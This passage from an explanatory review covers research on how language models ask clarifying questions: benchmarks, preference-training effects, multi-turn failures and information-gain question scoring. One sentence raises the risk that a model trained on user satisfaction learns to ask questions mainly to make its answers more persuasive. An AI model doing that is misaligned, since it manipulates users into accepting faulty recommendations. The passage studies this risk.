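GPT-5 gathered enough information in almost every logic conversation, partly by asking more questions than it needed. It also benefited from receiving each answer before choosing the next question. Huang and colleagues found that models usually got more of the facts they needed by spreading a given number of questions over several turns than by asking them all at once.

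Gemini 3 Flash had the opposite fault. It asked fewer than three questions on average when it needed three facts, and it often answered without enough information. Its 67.5% accuracy doesn't show this, because a model that gathered enough information 40.5% of the time and guessed yes or no otherwise would be right about 70% of the time. The same calculation gives 69% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 64% for Qwen3-30B, both close to their actual accuracy, so these models did about as well as random guessing when they lacked the facts.

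Stopping too early explains part of the failure for some models. The researchers repeated the logic test but rejected any answer that came before the third question. Qwen3-30B then gathered enough information 53.2% of the time, up from 27.5%, and Qwen3-4B did so 65.7% of the time, up from 56.0%. GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-20B, which already asked more than five questions on average, hardly changed. The rejection also signaled that the models needed more information, so the improvement doesn't mean they would have continued unprompted.

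The standard instructions included a similar hint, that the initial facts were insufficient. Without it, the share of logic conversations in which Qwen3-4B gathered enough information fell by 14 percentage points, while GPT-5-mini's result didn't measurably change. The scores in the table may overstate how well weaker models would do with real users, who seldom say that a request is incomplete.

Rankings also changed between kinds of problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro was near the bottom on logic problems but far ahead of GPT-5 on gene problems. A model's score on one of these tests is therefore a poor guide to how well it will ask questions elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash gathered enough information in about 99% of the harder mathematics problems with four missing numbers. Qwen3-30B did so in only 46% of those with one missing number, and when it failed, it had usually answered without asking anything. The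 study did not test any Claude models, or any OpenAI models later than GPT-5, as questioners.

### Recovering from a poor question

A bad first question did little harm as long as the model had turns to spare. Huang and colleagues compared logic conversations in which the first question asked for a needed fact with those in which only the second did. For 12 of 14 models, the share that ended with enough information differed by no more than five percentage points. The comparison leaves out conversations in which neither question asked for a needed fact, so it is weaker evidence about how often models recover. In Potash's Wikipedia game, which allowed no spare questions, a bad first question could lose the game.

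The models' written reasoning also shows them passing over better questions. In one problem, Qwen3-4B needed to know whether Alice was straightforward and whether she was weary. It wrote "Let's consider querying 'weary'" and then asked whether she was exuberant. On its next turn, it asked about "straightforward". The rules determine which facts are needed, so "weary" was a better question than "exuberant" whatever the answer turned out to be, whereas the scores from the city game depended on the answers.

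Across the logic problems, the researchers measured what share of the facts a model considered asking about on its first turn were needed. When that share was one standard deviation higher, the odds of eventually gathering enough information were about 70% higher, after adjusting for which model it was and how difficult the problem was. General remarks that more information was needed were not associated with higher odds.

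### The order of questions in medicine

In medicine, the right next question often depends on the last answer. The medical part of MT-InfoSeek uses 59 diagnostic pathways from textbooks and guidelines. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* gives the example of a patient with pain in the upper limb. If the pain is worst in the hand, the next question is whether the fingers change colour in the cold. If they don't, the model should ask whether a finger clicks or catches painfully when it bends, which would suggest trigger finger. Pain in the forearm leads to different questions.

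The researchers withheld up to four findings from the end of a pathway and added irrelevant questions to the list the model could choose from. With four findings missing, Gemini 3 Flash reached the right recommendation 77.5% of the time, GPT-5 65.6% and Qwen3-30B 33.9%. A language model played the patient, and in a checked sample, 7% of its replies were clearly wrong.

The order of questions appeared to matter even when a model eventually obtained every finding. Among conversations that began with three findings missing and recovered them all, GPT-5-mini was right in 82% of those that followed the pathway's order and 62% of those that didn't. The order may not have caused the whole difference, because both kinds of conversation ended with the same findings, and a model that knows the pathway is likely both to follow it and to interpret the findings correctly.

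A second experiment supports that explanation, suggesting that much of GPT-5-mini's poor questioning came from not knowing the medicine. When the model could consult all 59 pathways, its overall accuracy rose from 56% to 88%, and the gap between ordered and unordered conversations shrank to less than five points, although only 15 complete conversations were out of order. The share of conversations in which it obtained every finding rose from about a third to 70%.

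### Good questions, wrong answers

The Twenty Questions part of MT-InfoSeek has no fixed set of missing facts, so a program scored each question by the share of uncertainty it was expected to remove. The program calculated this from a list of possible targets that the player couldn't see. One person compared 200 pairs of questions without seeing the scores and agreed with the program on 76.5% of the pairs.

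Uncertainty fell quickly while models were finding the broad category, then levelled off when only similar candidates remained. Later questions were also less likely to have a clear yes-or-no answer for the remaining candidates. In one game, Qwen3-4B learned that the target was something like a bear, but went back to candidates that earlier answers had ruled out and guessed wrong.

More informative questions generally went with more correct guesses, but only loosely. In games about common animals, places, foods and objects, where GPT-5-mini answered the questions, those asked by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini removed almost the same share of uncertainty on average (20.5% and 20.3%), but GPT-5 named 54% of the targets and GPT-5-mini 42%. Gemini 3 Flash asked less informative questions than either (17.7%) but named 48%.

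Huang and colleagues tested how well models use answers, separately from how well they ask questions, by giving several models the same finished conversations and having each name the target. Stronger models named it correctly more often. A better method of choosing questions can't fix a failure to use the answers, so comparisons that report only the final answer measure both skills together.

### Deleted facts in trivia questions

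Rules and decision trees make the missing fact easy to define, but they don't look much like ordinary text. *Fact-level masking* creates a known gap in a written passage by deleting one sentence needed to answer a question. *Pragmatic Evaluation of Clarifying Questions with Fact-Level Masking* (2023) introduced the method using HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia.

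Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, used it to compare models with a person. The tested model sees the incomplete passage and asks one question. A small language model replies with one sentence from a pool of about 40, which includes the deleted one. Another small model then answers the trivia question with that sentence added. The researchers measured how much of the score lost by the deletion came back:

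$$\text{recovery} = 100 \times \frac{R_{\text{after the reply}} - R_{\text{fact missing}}}{R_{\text{all facts}} - R_{\text{fact missing}}}.$$

On a test of 400 questions, the score $R$, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 53.0 with a fact missing and 71.7 with all the facts. GPT-4o's clarifying questions raised it to 61.6, closing 46% of the gap. Questions written by one of the researchers raised it to 68.8, closing 84%. By these figures, GPT-4o recovered about 55% as much as the researcher, although the paper's introduction gives 48%.

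GPT-4o did only modestly better than simply repeating the trivia question. Repeating the question recovered 30%, probably because the model that replied favoured sentences with matching words. GPT-4o sometimes asked for facts it already had. For example, one passage stated that Roger Egeberg had served in the Nixon administration, and the task was to give the years that president was in office. GPT-4o asked which president Egeberg had served under, while the person asked when Nixon was president.

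Toles and colleagues also trained a model, Alexpaca, to ask better questions without human examples. They had Llama 3 8B write up to 40 questions for each passage, kept the first question that drew out the deleted sentence, and then trained the same model on the kept questions. Recovery on the full set of 7,404 examples rose from 27% to 37%, close to GPT-4o's 42%.

On the 400-question test, Alexpaca obtained the deleted sentence 45% of the time and GPT-4o 36%, but Alexpaca's questions improved the final answer in 72 cases, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. The researchers attribute this to their filter, which selected questions that recovered the deleted sentence, whether or not it helped. They also tried selecting questions by how much they improved the final answer, but this brought no statistically significant gain, possibly because that signal was noisier.

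## Conversation records and training data: why models answer instead of asking

Several models in the logic tests answered before they had the facts they needed. A common explanation is that developers train models on ratings of single replies, and a confident answer tends to look more helpful than a question. This training could lead a model to ask too rarely and guess what the user meant when it should have checked. It could also lead a model to waste turns on questions whose answers add little. Counting the questions in conversation records can reveal that a model asks too rarely, but not whether its questions are useful.

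### How rating single replies discourages questions

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on preferences. Raters, who may be people or other language models, read a conversation and compare possible next replies. Training then makes the model more likely to produce replies like the preferred ones. Some methods first train a reward model to predict the ratings. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model.

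Suppose a user asks when the football season starts, and 60% of people who ask this mean soccer while 40% mean American football. Raters score a reply 1 if it gives the date they wanted and 0 otherwise. Answering about soccer scores 0.6 on average. Asking "Which football do you mean?" scores 0, because it contains no date and the rating doesn't count the reply that follows. If raters could answer the question and read the next reply, they would all get the right date, and the question would score 0.9 even after a deduction of 0.1 for the extra turn.

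Such a rating also doesn't distinguish useful questions from useless ones. "Are you a keen fan?" scores 0 too, although the answer wouldn't show which sport the user meant. Real raters give questions some credit, but they have to imagine what the answers would lead to.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) proposed this explanation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* and called it speculation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives it some indirect support, reporting that preference models favoured structured replies 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. A one-line question is neither structured nor verbose, but these figures don't come from comparing questions with answers.

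### How often models and people ask

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared GPT-3.5 with people in the same conversations. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person supported, taught or tried to persuade another. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation and had it write its own version. GPT-4 then labelled both versions. The label "clarification" means checking the meaning of something already said, and "follow-up" means seeking further information, so most of the questions about the broken laptop would count as follow-ups.

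| Conversations | Clarifications, people | Clarifications, GPT-3.5 | Follow-ups, people | Follow-ups, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.1% | 0% | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| English teaching | 3.8% | 0.6% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Persuasion | 0.3% | 0% | 8.2% | 1.7% |

GPT-3.5 asked questions less often than people in every collection, though in teaching it asked follow-up questions only slightly less often. The paper's headline figure counts questions together with acknowledgements such as "I see", and models were 77.5% less likely than people to produce them.

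GPT-3.5 also asked at different points from the people. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa between GPT-3.5 and the people averaged 0.11 for follow-ups and 0.002 for clarifications. Two people agreed only moderately in the emotional support conversations (0.36 and 0.48), so there was often more than one reasonable place to ask.

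In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analyzed 55,344 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. They report that models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification. The models did so in 2% of their messages and their users in 6%, often because the users were trying to make sense of a model's reply. In a third collection, MultiWOZ, a person played the assistant and also clarified in 2% of messages. The clarification figures therefore don't show that models ask less than a person would in the same role.

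Other differences in these records are harder to dismiss. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users corrected the models in 18% of their messages and the human assistants in 3%. These comparisons are correlational, since the people using MultiWOZ had different tasks. In WildChat, 12% of first turns contained a correction or a restated request, compared with 30% of turns that came after one. This finding is also correlational, since an early misunderstanding could cause later ones, but a difficult request could also cause all of them.

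The researchers then built Rifts, a test made from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. A trained model selected requests after which users were likely to clarify, correct the assistant or follow up, along with some that needed no further discussion. Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked the expected kind of question only 2.2% of the time when the test called for one, and correctly refrained 96.1% of the time when it didn't. The 2.2% is probably too harsh, because the test counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a request that needs clarification, and many users would be happy with a list of causes. The scoring also checks only whether the model asks a question, not whether the question is good.

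These records and tests cover models released up to early 2025, and accounts from late 2026 differ on how much has changed. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) says models still rarely seek clarification in practice, while *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) says assistants increasingly ask. Some recent models ask too many questions. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), K2-Think V2 had a fairly high success rate but a strongly negative overall score, partly because it used too many turns.

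### What preference training changed

In their 2023 study, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model, to test whether training causes the shortage of questions. They first trained it to imitate example conversations, then used DPO on UltraFeedback, a synthetic set of preferences. They saved ten versions during each stage and tested them on the emotional support conversations. Imitation had no clear effect on how closely the timing of the model's questions matched people's. This agreement fell steadily during DPO, and its correlation with training steps was −0.70 for follow-ups and −0.78 for clarifications.

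This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the training and held the conversations fixed, but it comes from a single training run. It is more about when the model asks questions than how many it asks. Follow-ups fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages and clarifications rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, but both changes were within the margins of error. Before DPO began, the model already asked fewer follow-ups than people did, so preference training can't be the whole explanation. Imitation of the example conversations may contribute, since the assistant asked a question in only 11.8% of them.

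In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. That fits the explanation based on single-reply ratings, but it is a correlation, and the replies with questions may have been worse in other ways. The researchers also tested Llama 7B models that other developers had trained on real human preferences. DPO reduced the rate of clarifications, follow-ups and acknowledgements by 12.1% on average, and PPO, an older method that uses a reward model, reduced it by 7.0%.

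When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions, follow-ups rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of its messages, above the human rate of 27.9%. Their timing came somewhat closer to people's, with kappa rising from 0.12 to 0.26. Clarifications rose from 0% to 1.2%, but their timing matched people's slightly less well than chance would.

### Rewarding a question for what follows

If single-reply ratings are the problem, rewarding a clarifying question for its later effects should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this on short factual questions with several possible meanings. A model wrote six candidate clarifying questions for each factual question. Simulated users, each with a different intended answer, replied to every candidate, and the model then answered the original question. A candidate's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted.

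The researchers used these scores to train three small models with DPO. For comparison, they also trained the same models on the same candidates ranked by Starling, a reward model built from 3.8 million preferences between single replies. The results are F1 scores out of 100, which measure how well the final answers matched those the users wanted.

| Model | Before preference training | Ranked by single-reply reward | Ranked by later answers |
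|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

All of these models always asked exactly one question, so asking more often can't explain the differences. The experiment is causal evidence that the choice of reward affects how useful a model's questions are. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of looking ahead, because the later-answer score also used the correct answers, which Starling never had. Scores rose even for questions with only one meaning (from 31.0 to 38.3 for Llama 2). The simulated users knew the answer they wanted, so their replies may have given hints, although the researchers removed replies that contained the answer.

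Other versions could choose between asking and answering. Training on later outcomes raised the share of requests on which Llama 2 asked a question from 12% to 56%, but its choices matched human judgements of ambiguity only slightly more often than random choices at the same rate (53.7% against 52.1%). It was better at identifying when it could already answer a clear question correctly (61.9% against 55.4%).

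Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. To score a reply $m$ given the conversation so far $h$ and the user's goal $g$, they simulate several ways the conversation might continue, $f$, and average the reward $R^*$ for the whole exchange:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\right].$$

The reward is a score for achieving the goal, plus another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. The simulation runs for only a few turns to limit computation.

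One of their examples closely resembles the football case. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A gives code that also removes common words, which the user didn't request, while reply B asks about the user's requirements. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers A. Both replies score zero on task completion, because A's code is wrong and B has no code. When the reward includes the next two or three turns, B scores far higher, because the user's answers lead to correct code.

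A controlled comparison on document writing supports the example. Models trained with a reward that covered the next one to three turns produced documents closer to the target, with less text for the user to read, than models trained with the same reward applied only to the immediate reply. Only the number of future turns differed, so this comparison isolates the effect of looking ahead better than the one with Starling does. But it measures the whole conversation, so the model could have improved through better suggestions as well as better questions.

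On a separate test of ambiguous questions, the trained model asked for clarification 52.8% of the time when it was needed, compared with 16.3% for the original Llama 3.1 8B. It also asked unnecessarily on 27.7% of clear questions, up from 9.6%. The training made the model much more likely to ask, but only somewhat better at judging when to ask.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with a randomly chosen assistant. People using the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those using the original and took 10.4% less time. Instructing the original model to ask questions was less successful. Those users took longer than users of the trained model, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over", though one user of the trained model also reported having to repeat information. Because the assistants were randomly assigned, the benefit can be attributed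 to the training, but only to the training as a whole.

Rewarding user satisfaction is risky, even when it is measured at the end of a conversation. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people recommendations for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat. Some recommendations broke a requirement the person had been given. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. This group was more satisfied and felt better understood, but spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted faulty ones unchanged. A model trained to please users could learn to ask questions that mainly make its answers more convincing.

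### Early guesses that persist

The football example assumes that the user only has to correct a wrong guess. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that a wrong guess may do more harm than that. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one, a simulated user first asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later says that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that some melt, and that he wants 60. The user gives at most one new piece per turn, whether or not the model asks for it.

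The 15 models scored 39% lower on average in these conversations than with the original instructions. They kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces in one message, so the drop was caused mostly by spreading the information over several turns, rather than by the rewording. On four of the six kinds of task, the models usually attempted a full answer on the first turn, when they had little information.

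Two further findings suggest that the models kept relying on their early guesses. Answers grew longer with each attempt, and even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions, as if they still contained parts of earlier versions. When the user restated every fact at the end of the conversation, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 90.9 it scored when the same facts came in a single opening message. The earlier conversation must have caused that 14-point gap, although the test doesn't separate the effect of the model's guesses from that of the rest of the conversation. Failing to revise a guess is a problem with updating beliefs rather than with asking questions.

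The timing of the first attempt is weaker evidence. On programming and mathematics tasks, conversations scored 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth and 64.4 when it waited until the final fifth. Models may have guessed earlier on harder problems. Each conversation also ended at the first correct answer, so a correct first attempt would always count as late if the researchers measured progress against the conversation's actual length. Making a model wait might help, but these figures don't show by how much.

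Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the losses to a gap between what users intend and what models infer, rather than to a lack of ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to respond to information scattered across messages as they already did to complete instructions. The models then reached 92–100% of their single-message performance, which also suggests that they already had the ability. The paper adds that even frontier models still had the problem.

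### Well-formed questions that add nothing

Medical interviews, where the model must ask a question on every turn, provide the clearest case of poor questioning. For *Format Inertia* (2025), Lim, Kim and colleagues collected about 8,000 interviews between 40 doctors and a simulated patient. Most were short, with 69% lasting four to six turns and only 111 reaching twelve. The researchers trained models to imitate one of three sets of interviews: 1,000 with this natural mix of lengths, all 8,000, or 999 spread evenly over lengths from four to twelve turns. Each model then interviewed 100 simulated patients. A program checked the format of every question, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the question drew out new information useful for diagnosis. Its judgements agreed closely with those of two medical experts on a sample of 240.

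| Gemma 3 4B, trained on | Correct format | Useful questions |
|---|---|---|
| No interviews | 36.1% | 87.2% |
| 1,000, natural mix of lengths | 96.0% | 82.4% |
| 8,000, natural mix of lengths | 96.6% | 81.1% |
| 999, even mix of lengths | 96.7% | 89.1% |

After training on mostly short interviews, the model learned to write questions in the right form, but more of them were useless. Its questions also became more alike as an interview went on, which did not happen before training. In one example, a model asked on the fourth turn when the symptoms had started, then asked again on the tenth. The researchers also saw this in a Korean medical service, where a model began repeating questions about when the pain started and where it was after the eighth turn of a long interview.

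Changing the training set caused the difference in the models' questions, and the result was the same for Qwen2.5 3B and for versions of Gemma up to 27B. Ratings of single replies can't explain it, because these models learned by imitation. Changing the reward would therefore not remove every cause of poor questions. The amount of training data can't explain the result either, since the largest set produced the least useful questions. But longer interviews usually involved patients with more complex conditions, and the even mix contained more of these interviews. The models may have improved because they saw more long conversations, more difficult cases, or both.

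## Trials of question scoring against direct prompting

Structured query selection tries to improve a model's questions by adding a calculation before each one, rather than by training the model differently. Several groups have tested whether the calculation helps by having the same model play the same games, or deal with the same simulated customers and patients, with and without it.

### One round with six targets

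Most of these methods repeat the same steps:

1. List the possible targets.
2. Have the language model propose several candidate questions.
3. Predict the answer to every question for every possible target.
4. Calculate each question's expected information gain from the predictions.
5. Ask the question with the highest gain.
6. Remove the targets that the answer rules out, and start again.

Suppose a customer wants headphones and six pairs in the shop are equally likely to be the right ones. The entropy is $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits. The model proposes three questions and predicts what a customer who wanted each pair would answer:

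| Pair | "Should they go over the ear?" | "Do you want wireless?" | "Must they be waterproof?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | No | Yes | No |
| E | No | No | No |
| F | No | No | No |
| **Expected gain** | **1 bit** | **0.92 bits** | **0.65 bits** |

The assistant asks whether the headphones should go over the ear, and the customer says yes. That leaves A, B and C, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. All three are wireless, so asking about wireless would now gain no information. The waterproof question, which scored lowest before, would gain 0.92 bits because it separates B from the other two. Direct prompting does not make the model check for such changes in score, and GPT-3.5 often missed them in the eight-object game.

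The methods differ at almost every step. Researchers may supply the list of targets or have the model write it. Predicted answers may be either a definite yes or no, or a probability. Some methods, including Choudhury and colleagues' BED-LLM, score only the next question, while others simulate several turns ahead.

A higher success rate doesn't prove that the questions were better, because a program that scores questions against an accurate list of the remaining targets can also use that list to make the final guess.

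### Ten products, one customer

Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, avoided that problem by using the same program to pick the final product in every condition. They tested 150 shopping tasks, each with ten real products of one type, such as phone cases, and a simulated customer who wanted one of them. GPT-4 proposed eight yes-or-no questions at a time and judged which products fitted each possible answer. In one comparison condition, the researchers prompted GPT-4 only to act as the seller and ask questions. In another, they prompted it to think about which question would be best before asking.

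Asking the scored questions led to the right product more often after three turns than either comparison method did after four. The advantage appeared only from the second question on. This was expected, because a higher-scoring question is no better when the guess follows immediately.

GPT-4 both played the customer and predicted the customer's answers, so the predictions were probably more accurate than they would be for a real person. That accuracy favours a method that relies on predictions.

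### When nobody can list the targets

Unlike a shop's products, the programs that a user might want an assistant to write cannot all be listed. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) have the model write a sample of possible solutions and then use that sample to score questions.

The researchers first tested question scoring on a ten-turn animal guessing game, with no list of candidates provided. Before each question, the model named 20 animals, checked them against the earlier answers and replaced any that didn't fit. It then proposed five questions, and a program chose the one that divided the 20 animals most evenly. The researchers ran the game five times for each of 15 target animals and measured how highly the model ranked the true animal in a list of its ten best guesses.

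One of their comparisons tests whether models pass over better questions of their own. In both conditions, the model generated five questions from the same prompt. The model then picked the question it rated best in one condition, while the program picked by expected gain in the other. With GPT-3.5, the program's choices led to clearly better guesses. This is evidence that the model passed over better questions, which the city game couldn't provide. With GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model, the gap was much smaller.

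A sample of 20 animals was good enough to choose questions. When Kobalczyk and colleagues checked the chosen questions against a separate list of 500 animals, the scored questions also left fewer of those as possible answers. Weighting the 20 animals by the model's own probabilities worked worse than treating them as equally likely. However, the researchers had picked the targets themselves. Sensible weights might help with real users, whose requests are often predictable.

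The second test used programming tasks. Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. One sampled program turns [1, 2, 2, 3] into [1, 2, 3], and another, which drops every repeated number, turns it into [1, 3]. Asking the user what the function should return for that input separates the two programs, but asking about [1, 2, 3] would not, since both return it unchanged. The scoring program can check this by running both sampled programs, so it doesn't need a language model to predict answers.

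On 48 tasks from two programming benchmarks, with up to four questions each, the scored questions led to more accurate programs than questions the model wrote directly. The advantage was again smaller for more capable models. Questions about what the output should be were more informative than questions about whether a given output was right, but they would take a person more effort to answer.

### Battleship with people and models

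Battleship has about a billion possible ship arrangements, too many to check each question against all of them. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) instead scored questions on a random sample of boards consistent with what the player had seen.

In their cooperative version of the game, a captain tries to sink four ships on an eight-by-eight grid with at most 40 shots. The captain can also ask a partner who sees the whole board up to 15 yes-or-no questions. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs. Each model then played 54 games as captain on the same 18 boards, with GPT-5 as the partner.

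For each turn spent on a question, the model proposed up to ten candidates. A language model translated each one into a short Python program that works out the answer for any board. Running that program on the sampled boards gives $p$, the probability that the true answer is yes. The method assumes that the partner gets one answer in ten wrong, so the expected gain is

$$\mathrm{EIG} = H_b(0.1 + 0.8p) - H_b(0.1),$$

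where $H_b(x)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer that is "yes" with probability $x$. If $p$ is 0.3, the captain will hear "yes" 34% of the time and the question gains 0.46 bits. The maximum is 0.53 bits, the same as for the laptop's USB test with that error rate. After the answer, the program updates the boards' probabilities as in that example, so a mistaken answer does not eliminate the true board.

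Translating questions into code also made the answers more accurate. GPT-4.1 got 75.2% of people's questions about a board right when it answered directly, and 90.9% when it reasoned first and then wrote a program.

The targeting score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and rewards hitting every part of every ship with few wasted shots.

| Captain | Expected gain per question (bits) | Questions with zero gain | Targeting score | Questions per game |
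|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 | 2.8% | 0.615 | 8.2 |
| Llama-4-Scout, direct prompting | 0.242 | 18.5% | 0.367 | 14.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout, scored questions | 0.469 | 0.2% | 0.393 | 14.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout, program picks shots | 0.266 | 14.6% | 0.685 | 14.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, both | 0.479 | 0.1% | 0.741 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o, direct prompting | 0.296 | 14.6% | 0.450 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4o, scored questions | 0.476 | 1.2% | 0.471 | 14.3 |
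| GPT-4o, program picks shots | 0.348 | 6.2% | 0.727 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o, both | 0.501 | 0.3% | 0.753 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5, direct prompting | 0.470 | 0.2% | 0.716 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5, scored questions | 0.499 | 0% | 0.698 | 7.7 |

Under direct prompting, Llama-4-Scout wasted 18.5% of its questions and GPT-4o wasted 14.6%. For example, Llama asked whether there was a ship in row A when it could no longer learn anything from the answer. Question scoring almost eliminated such questions and raised Llama's average information gain by 0.227 bits, to 88% of the maximum.

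But the better questions hardly improved play. Llama's targeting score rose by 0.026 and GPT-4o's by 0.021. When a program used the answers to pick the most likely square for each shot, their scores rose by 0.318 and 0.277. A program that asked no questions and fired at the most likely square scored 0.614, about the same as people and far above either model under direct prompting. In this game, the two models' main weakness was using information. Once the program was picking the shots, scored questions added another 0.056 for Llama and 0.026 for GPT-4o.

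The full method adds a rule that the captain asks a question only if it should raise the chance that the next shot hits, after a 5% discount for the delay. With this rule added, Llama's score reached 0.764 and GPT-4o's reached 0.782. Llama's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against people and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5. With the full method, GPT-4o did about as well as Llama against both.

Grand and colleagues compared separate games played on the same board, rather than live matches, and gave the win to whichever captain sank all the ships in fewer shots. Questions didn't count against a captain, and both models using the full method asked almost all of the 15 allowed, while people and GPT-5 asked about eight. If questions had counted against a captain, as they do with a real user, the advantage over GPT-5 might have shrunk or disappeared.

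Under direct prompting, GPT-5 outperformed the average person. It asked about as many questions, but they were more informative. Its targeting score was also higher, and it needed 22.8 shots instead of 28.3. Scoring raised its average information gain by only 0.029 bits and did not significantly improve its play. Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o were the models with a large deficit in this game, and the study gives no reason to expect one in models stronger than GPT-5.

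The method also relied on a program that generates possible Battleship boards. Someone who knows the rules can write one, but an ordinary assistant has no such program for generating the things a user might mean. Real answers can also be wrong in ways that a fixed error rate doesn't capture. One human partner falsely said that the orange ship was vertical, and the captain's next shot hit the green ship. The researchers call this "benevolent lying", but a scoring program would treat it as a random mistake.

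### Guess Who?

Grand and colleagues repeated the test with *Guess Who?*, in which the player identifies a hidden character by asking about appearance. The player saw descriptions of 100 characters and had eight questions and one guess. Halving the candidates with each question would take seven questions, one fewer than the player had. The researchers ran 60 games in each setting.

| Player | Direct prompting | Scored questions | Program makes the guess | Both |
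|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 30.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 72.9% | 66.7% | 90.0% |

Scored questions mattered more in *Guess Who?* than in Battleship. A *Guess Who?* player learns only from the answers, whereas a Battleship captain who has learned little from questions can still learn from missed shots. When the model made its own guess, scored questions raised success by 15 percentage points for Llama and 11 for GPT-4o, although increases of that size could be chance in so few games. When a program made the guess from the answers, the increases were 17 and 23 points, and GPT-4o's is hard to explain by chance. This is good evidence that better questions help when the guesser makes full use of the answers.

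### Simulating the answers to come

All of these methods score a question by its immediate gain. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also counts the gains from questions that could follow. The language model proposes several questions and sorts the remaining possibilities by whether they would give a "yes" or a "no". For each possible answer, it proposes further questions and sorts again, for up to three steps. A program then adds up the gains along each branch of this tree of possible conversations, weights them by how likely the answers are, and averages over the follow-up questions.

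Each step's gain carries an extra penalty for uneven splits:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{expected gain}}{1 + |p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}|/\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ controls the size of the penalty. In tests with GPT-3.5, the penalty changed success rates by less than three percentage points on every task.

Hu and colleagues ran trials on guessing games, simplified medical diagnosis and technical troubleshooting. GPT-4 played the user throughout, and about 93% to 94% of its answers in a checked sample were right. The results below are for GPT-4 as the questioner, with the list of possible targets in its prompt. In the middle condition, the model also built a tree of questions and was told to halve the possibilities, but it evaluated the questions itself instead of having a program calculate their information gain.

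| Task | Direct prompting | Tree with the model's own judgements | Uncertainty of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, 111 everyday targets | 50.5% | 42.6% | 71.2% |
| Twenty Questions, collection of 1,854 objects | 30.5% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Diagnosis, 5 diseases | 91.3% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| Diagnosis, 15 types of disease | 72.3% | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Troubleshooting, 153 faults | 43.7% | 60.3% | 67.3% |

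Success rose on every task, and troubleshooting conversations shortened from 17.1 turns to 11.8. In both guessing games, the tree without the calculation (middle column) did worse than direct prompting, which suggests that the calculation helped in a way that planning alone did not. But Uncertainty of Thoughts also gave the model an updated list of the remaining possibilities whenever it proposed questions. Such a list helped a great deal in the city game, so it may account for some of the improvement here.

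The first version of the paper reported an average relative improvement of 57.8% over direct prompting, and the later version, which covers newer models, reports 38.1%. A large relative gain can be a small absolute one. For example, when Gemini 1.5 Pro had to write its own list of faults, its troubleshooting success rose from 9.15% to 19.0%, a relative gain of 108% but a rise of only about 10 percentage points. The 38.1% average corresponds to about 11 percentage points across the five main models and five sets of tasks, with and without a supplied list.

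### Lookahead, and answers that don't settle things

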